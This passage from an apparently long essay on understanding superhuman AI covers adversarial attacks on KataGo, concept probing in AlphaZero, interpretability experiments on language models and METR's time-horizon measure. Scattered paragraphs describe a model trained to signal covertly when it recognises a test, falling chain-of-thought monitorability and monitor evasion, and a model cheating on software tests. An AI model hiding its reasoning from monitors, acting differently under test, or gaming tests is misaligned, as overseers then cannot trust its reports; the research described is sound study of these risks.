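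KataGo's developer added positions of this kind to its training. In 2024 members of the same team tested three ways of making Go programs more robust: training on positions from the attack, alternating many rounds of attack and defence, and using a different type of neural network. These programs resisted the original attack much better, but newly trained attackers could still beat all of them.

KataGo had played millions of games against itself without exposing the flaw, because a program that fails to recognize when a ring of stones is in danger won't attack one either. Someone could have watched those games for a lifetime and learned a great deal about Go without discovering it. None of the researchers could play nearly as well as KataGo, but they found the flaw because they could tell who had won a game and could have a program try things that no sensible opponent would.

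Pelrine could also say what KataGo would neglect and under what conditions, and he could set up those conditions even though KataGo was free to play differently, so he knew more than a list of winning moves. This is both act prediction and at least the beginning of an explanation. It explains little about how KataGo chooses its good moves, and winning the games couldn't show why the network misjudges rings in the first place.

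The flaw also affects the studies that use KataGo to grade human play. Cerioli and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks can misjudge certain configurations of groups. Professionals rarely build rings of this kind, so the studies' averages are probably sound. But if a researcher had used KataGo to grade the games Pelrine won against it, KataGo would have given his winning moves low scores until shortly before the end.

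### What Go researchers could take for granted

The rules of chess and Go define winning, so observers could treat AlphaGo's move on the fifth line as an attempt to win and ask how it worked. Someone studying an AI agent that negotiates contracts may not have an agreed measure of success. The company might judge a contract by its price, while its staff might care more about whether the supplier is pleasant to deal with.

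The record of professional Go is also unusually good. It contains every move of each game, and the rules have changed so little that a program can evaluate a move from 1950 as easily as a recent one. Historians of an AI agent's work would need an equally full record of its inputs before they could put another system in the same position and see what it would do, as the researchers did with KataGo 5.8 million times.

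The comparison is unfair to AI agents in one respect, because a language model can answer questions in words and discuss objections, while KataGo can only give moves and numbers. Browne and Roycroft would have welcomed a database that could explain its moves in words, as long as the explanations were true.

KataGo also could not detect that an opponent was running an experiment, and it had no reason to play differently if it could. Pelrine could set the same trap game after game because the program retained nothing from earlier games.

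## Experiments that extract a chess program's concepts and teach them to people

Donald Michie, who wanted engineers to build programs that people could follow, also proposed a way to test whether people had acquired a program's knowledge. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the three grades of machine learning he defined in 1988. A weak learner gets better at predicting as it processes more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols, such as a written rule. An ultra-strong learner also teaches people the rule so that they perform measurably better than they could by studying the data alone.

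People may find a rule clear and still apply it wrongly, so Michie's test is to give them the rule and count their correct answers on new cases. Their results are compared with those of people who studied without the rule, because people also improve with practice.

Stephen Muggleton and colleagues ran the first such trial in 2018. Their program learned a relational concept (one defined by how things are connected, like "ancestor"). Participants couldn't reliably work out the concept from the training examples, but they could apply the program's written definition to new cases.

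In a follow-up with a less encouraging result, *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai and colleagues taught people simple two-player games using rules that a program had learned. People given rules within a "cognitive window", a limit on how much a person can take in, did significantly better than people who taught themselves, but people given rules outside it did significantly worse. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) proposes that a rule does harm when learning it means searching through more possibilities than working memory can manage. If so, an observer who asks a superhuman system for a complete account of its reasons could end up more confused.

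### Looking for human concepts in AlphaZero

The programs in these trials produced written rules, but most of the strongest game programs don't. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned only from games it played against itself. Its neural network takes in a position, gives each possible move a probability and forecasts the game's result. The program then uses these estimates to search possible continuations and choose a move. The network processes the position through about twenty layers of arithmetic. Each layer produces a new list of numbers, with no labels to show what they mean.

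McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to test whether these numbers contained concepts that chess players would recognise. Their probes multiply each number in a layer by a weight and add the results. To build one for "the player to move is in check", the researchers label thousands of positions as check or not check, then adjust the probe's weights, leaving the network unchanged, until the total gives the right label as often as possible. If the probe also works on new positions, the layer carries that information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

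The team took some concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and programmed another 116. They ranged from simple facts, such as whether a player has both bishops, to broad judgements, such as how freely the pieces can move. The researchers saved copies of the network at different stages of its training and trained a separate probe for each concept at each layer of each copy. They could then plot where in the network each concept appeared and at what stage of training.

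A probe reveals very little if it recovers something from a later layer that anyone could count in the original position, such as which side has more pawns. The researchers therefore ran the same probes on the raw position and on an untrained network with random connections. A probe showed that training had made a concept easier to read only if it did better on the trained network than on both of these.

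Many concepts showed such an improvement. The probes typically did poorly until about 32,000 steps into a training run of a million. After that, accuracy rose quickly through the early layers and levelled off by about the tenth layer. In an earlier version of the paper, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) also tried to predict the network's forecasts from human concepts. Early in training, the forecasts depended mainly on material, meaning the value of the pieces each side had left. King safety and mobility became important only later. AlphaZero's development differed in part from the history of human chess, since it began with different openings and tried a greater variety of moves.

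Some of the probes' disagreements with human concepts were informative, not just noise. In 12 of the positions with the largest errors, a probe trained to reproduce Stockfish's overall score scored White's position much higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring formula presumably still counted the queen because it was on the board, while AlphaZero's network seems to have accounted for its loss.

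### Why the human concepts may not be the whole

Researchers have to choose a concept before they can probe a network for it, so they may find familiar concepts without understanding the rest of the network. McGrath and colleagues found many human concepts in AlphaZero, but this can't show that the network contains nothing else.

Their results suggest that it does contain more. Accuracy stopped rising about halfway through the network, so the later layers must be choosing moves or computing features that weren't on the researchers' list. The probe for Stockfish's measure of threats became more accurate as AlphaZero improved, then less accurate as it improved further. AlphaZero may have stopped relying on Stockfish's measure, or it may have stored the same measure in a form that a simple sum couldn't extract. The team also searched the layers for patterns without using human labels and found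 a few that made sense, such as which squares the opponent's pieces could reach. But most patterns in the later layers remain uninterpreted, according to *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026).

A probe also can't show that the program uses what the probe finds. A mechanic may be able to tell a car's speed from the sound of its engine, but muffling the sound won't slow the car. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures correlation, not causation. To show that AlphaZero moved a rook because its king was unsafe, researchers would have to alter the numbers that represent king safety and see whether the program chose a different move.

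### Searching for concepts that people lack

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people didn't. They used AlphaZero's own choices to find them, because training an ordinary probe requires positions labeled with the concept, and nobody could label positions with a concept that nobody knew.

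When AlphaZero searches, it compares many possible sequences of moves and chooses one. The researchers assumed that the choice usually has a reason, and looked inside the network for something that separated the chosen sequence from the rejected ones. Suppose the network describes each position with just three numbers. The chosen sequence leads to (2, 5, 1) and a rejected one leads to (2, 1, 3). The first number is the same in both, so it can't explain the choice. The weights (0, 1, 0) separate the positions by giving them scores of 5 and 1. The weights (0, 1, −1) also separate them, with scores of 4 and −2, but use two of the numbers when one is enough.

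The real network has far more numbers, and the weights have to separate the preferred sequence from several rejected ones at each position. The method picks the set of weights that does this with the smallest sum, ignoring minus signs, which makes most of the weights zero. This list of weights is called a sparse concept vector. The researchers also searched for vectors on which the preferred sequence scores lower than the rejected ones, since a player may choose a plan to avoid something.

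A vector like this could easily be a coincidence, so the researchers tested whether each one could be taught. They collected positions in which the vector separated AlphaZero's plan from the alternatives, and used them to train another program that didn't know the concept. If the program learned to play similar positions faster than it otherwise would, the vector probably represented something useful. In the 2023 version of the paper, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues report that 97.6% of the vectors failed this test.

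The vectors that passed the first test also had to be new. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, and then positions from grandmasters' games. In two of the later layers, AlphaZero's games varied in more independent ways than the grandmasters' games. The second test kept only vectors containing information that was present in AlphaZero's games and missing from the human ones, which removed 27.1% of them. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first test and 17 or 18 passed both.

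A concept counts as "new" here if it is absent from how AlphaZero's network represents a sample of human games. Grandmasters might already know such a concept well but rarely get a chance to use it.

The teachability test limits the conclusions more seriously. Most of the vectors it rejected were probably meaningless, but some may have represented real concepts that are hard to teach by example. The method also assumes that a weighted sum can pick out each concept, and Schut and colleagues accept that it may miss concepts stored in a more complicated way. The study could therefore show that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but not how many.

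One of the surviving concepts appears in a position where White's queen and rooks are lined up against a weakened Black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on Black's king and gives Black time to reorganise, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any label oversimplifies it.

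### Teaching four grandmasters

The students were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, each of whom had held a world title of some kind. In the first phase, they solved puzzles on three or four of the concepts, with four puzzles for each concept. In the second, they studied AlphaZero's solutions, and in the third, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

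Schut and colleagues reported the scores as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| Second | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| Third | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| Fourth | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

The lesson helped the first grandmaster most, who matched AlphaZero's answers on no puzzles before it and five after. It largely failed for the fourth, who got only one more puzzle right, which could easily have been luck. Even after the players had studied AlphaZero's solutions, more than half of the four players' combined answers to the new puzzles differed from AlphaZero's.

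The grandmasters' comments suggested that they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans. The scores are better evidence, though, because a strong player can appreciate a plan after seeing it and still fail to find the next one.

### Other explanations for the improvement

Schut and colleagues call their study a preliminary proof of concept. If the 52 puzzles were independent, a gain of 11 would be fairly unlikely to happen by chance, but other explanations are harder to rule out.

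The players may have improved because the puzzles in the third phase were easier. Those puzzles had to be new, because a player who saw the same position twice could remember the answer. But the researchers could have given two of the four players the third-phase puzzles first. If all four had still improved, the difference in difficulty couldn't have been the reason.

The players may also have learned to distrust the obvious move, which is much simpler than learning a concept. Anyone who sees AlphaZero reject one natural attacking move after another will soon develop this suspicion. In the position with the queen, it alone would rule out the rook capture. It would help the players match AlphaZero more often on puzzles of this kind, but make them play worse in ordinary games, where the obvious move is usually good.

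There was also no control group. Michie's standard requires people to do better than they would by studying alone, and Ai and colleagues made that comparison. Four grandmasters who spent the same time studying AlphaZero's moves in randomly chosen positions might have improved just as much. If so, the grandmasters would still have learned from AlphaZero, but the search for concepts would have added nothing.

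Marking answers by whether they matched AlphaZero's is a poor way to measure chess skill. A position can have several good moves, and a grandmaster who found a better one than AlphaZero did would have scored nothing. It is the right measure for an observer studying AlphaZero, though, because matching AlphaZero's move in a new position is act prediction. On that reading, the players' success at predicting AlphaZero on these puzzles rose from 25% to 46%.

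The players were also some of the best in the world. Schut and colleagues chose them partly because people most easily learn what is just beyond their present ability. They also hoped that champions could pick up a concept from examples, without a verbal explanation. Weaker players might have learned nothing. Social scientists studying a superhuman system will rarely be as close to its level as Gukesh is to AlphaZero's.

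A stronger trial would randomly assign perhaps a hundred players of different strengths to two groups. One group would study AlphaZero's moves in positions chosen for a concept, and the other would study its moves in randomly chosen positions. Half of each group would take the two sets of puzzles in reverse order. In some puzzles the natural move would be best, to identify players who had learned only to distrust natural moves. A separate engine would score each answer by how much it reduced the player's chance of winning, so that good alternatives received credit. The players would take another test a month later.

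Finally, the players who did best would write down what they thought the concept was, and the researchers would give these descriptions to people who had never seen the examples. If those people improved too, at least one player would have put part of AlphaZero's knowledge into words.

### Explaining an engine's moves in words

Language models can already write reasons for a chess engine's moves, and Press and Golubev tested whether these reasons hold beyond the examples that prompted them. They started with 100 positions from master-level games in which Stockfish 18, the strongest current engine, gave one side a modest advantage after the best move but not after a weaker one. For each position, they had Stockfish play on from both moves in several ways, which produced one group of boards that kept the advantage and another of boards that lost it.

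They showed a language model four boards from each group and asked for features that were true of the first group and false of the second. The model had to write each feature as a short computer program so the researchers could check it automatically on new boards. The new boards included eight from each group and eight "nearby" boards, on which the player had started with the best move but gone wrong later. Nearby boards look much like the good ones, so they expose features that fit by accident. In one position, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated good boards from bad ones, but it was also true of a nearby board on which the advantage was gone.

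A feature's score is its accuracy on whichever of the three groups it handles worst. When the researchers simply asked for explanations, eight leading language models averaged between 3% and 17%. For one position, Anthropic's Opus 5 proposed the feature "each side has a queen and at least one rook". This fitted the examples but was also true of every nearby board, so it scored zero. The models often relied on surface details like these rather than ideas that carry over to other positions.

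Press and Golubev then had each model build a stock of features before explaining any moves. The model proposed features one at a time, and a program tested them on 200,000 positions, keeping those that were more common in winning positions than in losing ones and discarding near-duplicates. To explain a move, the method picked the stored features that best fitted it. This raised the average for each of the eight models. Anthropic's Fable 5 improved the most, from 3.1% to 29.6%.

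These scores are easy to misread because each is the worst of three results. A rule that tossed a coin for every board would give a chess player no useful information, but it would average about 35%, which is higher than any of the models. The models score lower because their features tend to be true of nearly all the boards from one position, or of hardly any. The scores are more useful for comparing features. Press and Golubev found that sets of features with higher scores agreed more often with Stockfish about which of two continuations was better.

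The evidence from human judges was weaker. Fifteen titled players compared pairs of explanations and preferred the new method's in 59.9% of 232 choices. The uncertainty interval, 48.5% to 70.9%, includes 50%, so they may have had no real preference. When two players judged the same pair, they agreed only 63% of the time.

Players can also prefer an explanation without learning from it. To meet Michie's standard, they would have to choose better moves after reading it. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) applied that standard in another setting and concluded that explanations written by language models were not yet good enough to teach people a strategy for active learning (choosing what to ask about next). Newer models may do better.

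Press and Golubev caution that their score measures how well an idea separates good positions from bad ones, not whether it matches the engine's reasoning. Their method doesn't use Stockfish's internal calculations. It might produce the explanation that a move is good because it puts the enemy king under pressure, which could be true and helpful even if nothing in those calculations corresponds to "pressure".

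A player who wants to improve can ignore the difference, but it matters to an observer who wants to predict what Stockfish will do in other positions. Suppose the observer moves one pawn, which leaves the pressure on the king unchanged but allows the opponent to win a rook six moves later. The explanation still predicts the same move, but Stockfish will probably detect the danger and choose another.

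Connecting a language model to the inside of a chess network is one way to bring the model's explanations closer to the network's calculations. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, did this with Leela Chess Zero, a program similar to AlphaZero, and called the result QUEEN. They froze both networks and trained new connections between them by asking questions about the board, such as which pieces could give check. Further training taught the language model to choose moves and explain them. QUEEN reached an estimated rating of 2697 on the scale of the chess website Lichess, where the median grandmaster is rated 2730. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger general-purpose model from OpenAI, reached 2071.

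QUEEN explained chess less well than it played. On a scale from 1 to 5, it scored 2.76 for using chess concepts correctly, compared with 3.61 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it sometimes described patterns that weren't on the board. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the judge and may have favoured its own explanations, and no human players took part. Still, Bhaskar and colleagues accept that invented patterns are a weakness of their method, because these errors can pass from one round of training to the next.

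They also checked whether QUEEN was simply copying Leela's preferred move and making up an explanation for it. In 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela 538 times, so it wasn't just copying. But QUEEN could still choose a move for one reason and give another. An observer also can't rely on QUEEN to explain Leela's play, because in those 538 positions it was justifying a move Leela would not have played.

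An observer could test QUEEN's explanation of a move by removing the threat named as the reason for it and running QUEEN again on the changed position. The annotator in the first section tested her story about the rook in the same way.

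## Reading the internal states of language models

An observer can change a chess program's input by removing a threat from the board. With a copy of the network, they can also keep the board the same and change the numbers the network computes from it.

A researcher can run a language model on a prompt, save every number it computes, then run it again with the same random numbers and one internal value changed. The model keeps no memory of the first run, so any difference in the output comes from that change. The researcher can therefore see directly what the model would have done in other circumstances. No social scientist has been able to do this with a person. A psychologist who wants to know whether a bonus made someone work harder on Tuesday can't observe the same Tuesday without the bonus, so she compares groups of people who did and didn't get one.

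Companies can read the internal states of their own models, and anyone with enough computing power can read those of an open-weight model, whose connection strengths the developer has published. For the strongest commercial models, outside researchers usually see only the output text.

### From correlation to cause

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) built probes for ideas that a prompt implies but doesn't name, such as China. They recorded the internal states of Anthropic's model Sonnet 4.5 on prompts containing different hints at China and different questions about it. They then averaged these states and subtracted the average for all the ideas in the study, which left a pattern specific to China.

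Like the probes of AlphaZero, this showed only a correlation, so the researchers also changed patterns inside the model. In their simplest experiment, the model had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". It answered 8. The word "spider" wasn't in the prompt or the answer, but the researchers found a pattern for it in the middle layers. They then swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" patterns and changed nothing else. For example, a state with five units of "spider" and one of "ant" would now have one of "spider" and five of "ant". After the swap, the model answered 6 instead of 8.

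Random damage might also have made the answer wrong, but it would rarely have produced the right number of legs for an ant. On 50 prompts that needed a similar unspoken step, the swap produced the predicted new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the answers directly worked only in later layers, while swapping the unspoken step typically took effect about 17% earlier in the network. The model therefore seems to have identified the animal first and then the number of legs. This suggests that the researchers were not only swapping answers, which was a concern because the "spider" pattern might have contained a little of the answer "8".

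### Patterns for words the model could say

The researchers used a method that produces a list of words for any internal state, so they didn't have to guess that the model would represent a spider. For each layer, they calculated how changing each number in the internal state slightly would affect the model's tendency to produce each word in its vocabulary, either next or later in the text. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts to separate the model's general tendency to produce a word from effects specific to one prompt. The method is called the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical term for a table of such rates of change.

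Suppose a state has only two numbers, 3 and 1. On average, each unit of the first number adds 2 to the score for "spider" and nothing to the score for "ant", and each unit of the second adds 1 to "spider" and 4 to "ant". "Spider" scores 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7 and "ant" scores 3 × 0 + 1 × 4 = 4, so the lens lists "spider" first.

When Opus 4.5, a larger model, calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. When a model processed a protein's raw sequence, a string of letters that most people can't interpret, the lens produced words for the protein's function. This example matters for studying superhuman systems because an observer could use the lens to see what the model had recognized, even if they couldn't have recognized it themselves, and then look the protein up.

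Other swaps showed which tasks depended on these patterns. The team gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the language was French when asked to name it, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens had shown "Spanish" during all these tasks, so an observer who only read the states would have wrongly concluded that the pattern was guiding the continuation too.

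The swaps often failed. In a test with countries, months, animals and number words, the researchers swapped one item for another and asked the model various questions about the item. The model's top answer matched the new item in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or the lens may have found the wrong patterns for them.

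These patterns accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the model's internal numbers at any layer, but they can strongly affect its answers. In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport. They split the pattern for each possible answer into the part the lens could read, which made up about 6–7% of the variation, and the rest. When they replaced the readable part with another item's, that item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the rest.

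The researchers also suppressed the ten strongest word patterns at each point in the text. The model could still judge whether a review was positive and answer multiple-choice questions, but at the heaviest setting it got almost none of the two-step questions right. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the two-step questions to planning a shopping trip, which people can describe, and the other tasks to adjusting posture, which people do without noticing.

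Anthropic invited outside experts to comment. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe the swaps as an experiment that neuroscientists would love to do but can't yet. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the insides of language models, reproduced the main findings on an open-weight model. In some of his prompts, though, swapping the unspoken step and swapping the answer worked about equally well, so the evidence that the steps are separate is less clear for that model. He expects the lens to be most useful for suggesting hypotheses, and to produce many false alarms. He also distinguishes finding the variables a model uses from finding the procedure that computes them. The spider experiment found a variable but didn't show how the model gets from "ant" to 6.

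### What a complete record can miss

In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording asked whether the methods of neuroscience could explain a system that engineers already understood completely, the MOS 6502 microprocessor used in early home computers and game consoles. They simulated its roughly 3,500 transistors while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record every transistor at every moment, which nobody can do with the neurons of a human brain.

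Jonas and Kording removed the chip's transistors one at a time. Some removals stopped all three games, and some stopped only one. Each transistor helps with some simple operation, such as adding two numbers, and one game may happen to need an operation that the others don't. A researcher who didn't know how the chip worked might have concluded that some transistors were specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no meaningful connection with brightness. None of the standard analyses revealed how the chip was organised.

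The study gives reason for caution about interventions as well as correlations, since removing a transistor is an intervention. One reply is that the experiments were crude. Three video games are an odd set of behaviours to study, and making the chip add 2 and 3, then 2 and 4, would have revealed the adding circuit sooner. Another reply is that a designed chip is a poor model of a brain or a trained network, which can usually lose a single unit without much effect.

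The language-model experiments are a better reply because they tested a more specific prediction. Researchers who removed a transistor could predict only that something would break, while those who swapped the model's internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" predicted that the answer would be 6. A false account of what the pattern did would probably have failed that test. However, Gurnee and colleagues already knew how many legs ants have and what step a person would take to reach the answer. Someone studying a system that solves a problem no human can solve might lack such knowledge, like a neuroscientist who studies a chip without having heard of an adding circuit.

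The chip was a useful test case because the right answer was known. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to create a similar test for language models. They trained a model to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it recognised that it was being tested, but not to mention this in words. They then tried ten probes, 22 versions of the Jacobian lens readout and a language model trained to answer questions about internal states. None reliably predicted when the symbol would appear.

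They had built all these tools on the model before its extra training, which may have made the task harder. The symbol might also depend partly on something other than recognising a test. Still, the result shows that an observer who fails to detect a state can't conclude that it is absent.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering, in text called a chain of thought. This resembles the think-aloud method in psychology, in which people say their thoughts aloud as they solve a problem. Anyone can read the text without access to the model's internals.

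A model's written reasoning is most informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. Gurnee and colleagues found that suppressing the word patterns harmed a model's performance on mathematical problems much less when the model could write out the steps. They interpret this to mean that the written steps held intermediate results the model would otherwise have had to hold internally.

When a model can solve a problem without writing out its steps, its explanation of how it did so may be a plausible invention. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. It had answered correctly and had no obvious reason to mislead, but an observer would have had to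 look inside the network to find the real method. Dehaene and colleagues point out that people also make up explanations of their own mental processes.

Written reasoning may also become less useful as models improve. Gizmodo (2026) quotes OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra, which found a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models, meaning that it was harder to tell from the text what the model was doing. OpenAI adds that its findings about evading monitors come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade them, and that it has seen no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text. These caveats make the finding weaker evidence about everyday use, but it is more credible because OpenAI had the most reason to want the opposite result.

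Astra also uses a looped design, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work before it writes anything. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the design so far that people could no longer follow any of a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping the reasoning readable.

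### Alien concepts or shared ones

The Jacobian lens can only return words from the model's vocabulary, so it would produce human words even if the model's most important concepts had no human equivalent. Gurnee and colleagues report that the words usually make sense. When a word doesn't, they can't tell whether it reflects noise, a concept that no single word covers, or something real that they fail to recognise.

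Chris Olah, a pioneer of research into the insides of neural networks, has a conjecture about how easy networks are to understand as they become more capable. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) describes it, though Evan Hubinger, who posted it as evhub, warns that it is his own interpretation. On this view, very simple networks are easy to understand. Somewhat more capable ones use muddled concepts because they can't yet form the tidy ones people use. The concepts become clear near human ability and increasingly alien beyond it, because the system has found better concepts than ours.

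The evidence for this curve is thin. In an exchange reproduced in *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, Nanda doubts that the muddled stage exists in language models, because the smallest ones are easier to interpret than large ones. The other participant replies that this is what we should expect from the curve if the smallest models come before that stage. The probe for threats in AlphaZero became more accurate and then less accurate as the program improved, but this is only a hint of the later stages, since it concerns one concept in one program.

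A rival hypothesis is that capable systems come to represent the world in the same way, because they are all learning about the same world. Minyoung Huh and colleagues called this the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. They took captioned pictures and listed which others a vision model placed closest to each one. They did the same for the captions with a language model, then counted how many entries the lists shared. The lists from better language models overlapped more with those from the vision models, although neither kind of model had learned from the other. But even in the best case, the lists shared only about 16% of their entries.

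Even complete agreement between AI systems wouldn't show that they share our concepts. The image-recognition networks that Andrew Ilyas and colleagues studied responded to features that people can't see. Separately trained networks tend to pick up the same features, which helps explain why an altered image that fools one network often fools others. Language models may be closer to us because they learn from human writing, but this is a weaker reason to expect human concepts in what they discover for themselves than in what they learned from us.

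### New words

If a system's concepts don't match any existing words, people could invent words for them. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed this in 2025. They wanted words for concepts that only people or only machines have, at a level of detail that both could use.

To teach a model a new word, researchers add it to the vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it. Hewitt and colleagues created one word that controlled the length of a model's answers and another that made its answers more varied. Both words expressed human concepts, so these experiments show that people can teach a model a word, which is easier than learning one from it.

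In a later paper, Hewitt and colleagues prompted models to define the new words. They tested each definition by substituting it for the word in a prompt and checking whether it had the same effect. Some definitions passed, but the team also found what they called machine-only synonyms, words that had the same effect on the model as a new word even though people could see no connection between the two. So a definition can pass this test without helping a person understand the word. Michie's test, in which people predict what the model does in new cases, would show whether they had learned anything from a word.

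People have learned such words before, as when John Nunn named the "third-rank defence" in chess. But he could name it because people could see the pattern on the board. Naming a concept that depends on a thousand small conditions would not make it easier to understand.

### Whether anything is beyond human understanding

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that every kind of mind has limits. He called a mind "cognitively closed" to something if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to understand that thing. Monkeys, for example, will never understand electrons. McGinn thought that people might likewise never understand how the brain produces consciousness. If he is right that human minds have such limits, a more capable AI system might act for reasons that no amount of research would let us understand.

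The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). Any general-purpose computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. Deutsch argues that people are similarly universal and can understand anything that anyone can explain. In his view, a superior system would be faster and have more memory, but people can make up the difference with time, paper and computers.

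The argument's weak point is that calculating isn't understanding, as the example of working through Deep Blue's moves on paper shows. There would also have to be a threshold for being able to understand everything in principle, and it would be odd if it fell exactly between animals and people. Some people never learn quantum mechanics despite years of effort. Deutsch can reply that they lack time, interest or good teaching, but nobody can test this by giving them unlimited amounts of each.

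McGinn's claim is just as difficult to test. When scientists fail to explain something, they can't tell whether they have reached a permanent limit or need more time. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, 2025) notes that claims that something can never be explained have a very poor record. In 1903 the physicist Lord Kelvin still thought that life required a vital principle beyond physics and chemistry. The essay also argues that intelligence must have some regular structure, because the same brains that evolved to make hand axes could also build nuclear reactors. Deep Blue could outplay every human at chess, and its programmers understood all the principles behind it.

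The essay expresses less confidence about language models. The machinery behind a single behaviour might be spread across a thousand places in the network, so there may be no short description of it, just as there may be none for a 243-move win in chess. The essay compares this to a burning log. Scientists understand fire, but perhaps nobody will ever be able to look at a log and say which splinter will become the first ember to float away. A social scientist who asks why a model took one particular step is asking a similar question. Unlike someone watching a fire, though, they can run the same model again with a single part removed.

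## Measuring abilities above the human range

Measuring an ability is often easier than explaining it, because whoever sets a test doesn't need to be able to pass it. An examiner with a pocket calculator can multiply the primes 7,919 and 6,841, give a candidate the result, 54,173,879, and ask for the two primes. Multiplying takes seconds, but finding the primes by hand could take all day. The examiner can make the question harder just by choosing larger primes.

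Contests can measure ability without an examiner who knows the answers. A tournament organiser who plays chess badly can still see who won and use the Elo formula to turn the results into ratings. Social scientists can use both tests and contests to measure subjects far cleverer than themselves, as long as they can find questions or opponents at about the subject's level.

### When the questions are too easy

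Psychologists use item response models to work out how much a test reveals. An item is a single question. In the simplest model, the probability that a subject answers an item correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b))),

where *a* is the subject's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *e* is about 2.718. A subject whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. This is the Elo formula in different units, with one unit of ability worth about 174 rating points.

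A tester learns little from an answer they could have predicted. Statisticians measure how much they can learn from a test item as P × (1 − P), where P is the probability that the subject answers correctly, and call this the item's information. It is highest when the item's difficulty matches the subject's ability.

| How far the subject's ability exceeds the item's difficulty | Chance of a correct answer | Information per item | Items needed to equal 100 matched ones |
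|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 2 units | 88% | 0.105 | 238 |
| 5 units | 99.3% | 0.0066 | about 3,800 |

Suppose one subject's ability is five units above the difficulty of a 100-item test and another's is six units above it. On 100 items matched to the first subject's ability, they would score about 50 and 73. On the easy test, both get full marks about 40% of the time, and otherwise one or two mistakes usually decide which scores higher. Full marks also put no upper limit on estimated ability, because the higher the assumed ability, the better the model fits a perfect score.

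The examiner's mistakes also matter more. The first subject averages 0.67 errors on the easy test, so if the answer key contains two wrong answers, the subject will lose more marks to the key than to its own errors. Making every item five units too hard wouldn't help, because both subjects would then fail almost everything.

### Hours of human work

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known measure of what AI agents can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, and the agent usually finishes several times faster.

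METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a curve much like the one above, using the logarithm of the human time as the measure of difficulty, and finds the human time at which the agent's chance of success falls to 50%.

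In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five take 16 hours or more. Nearly all the tasks are therefore too easy for an agent with a 16-hour horizon, and its score depends on the few long ones. In May METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

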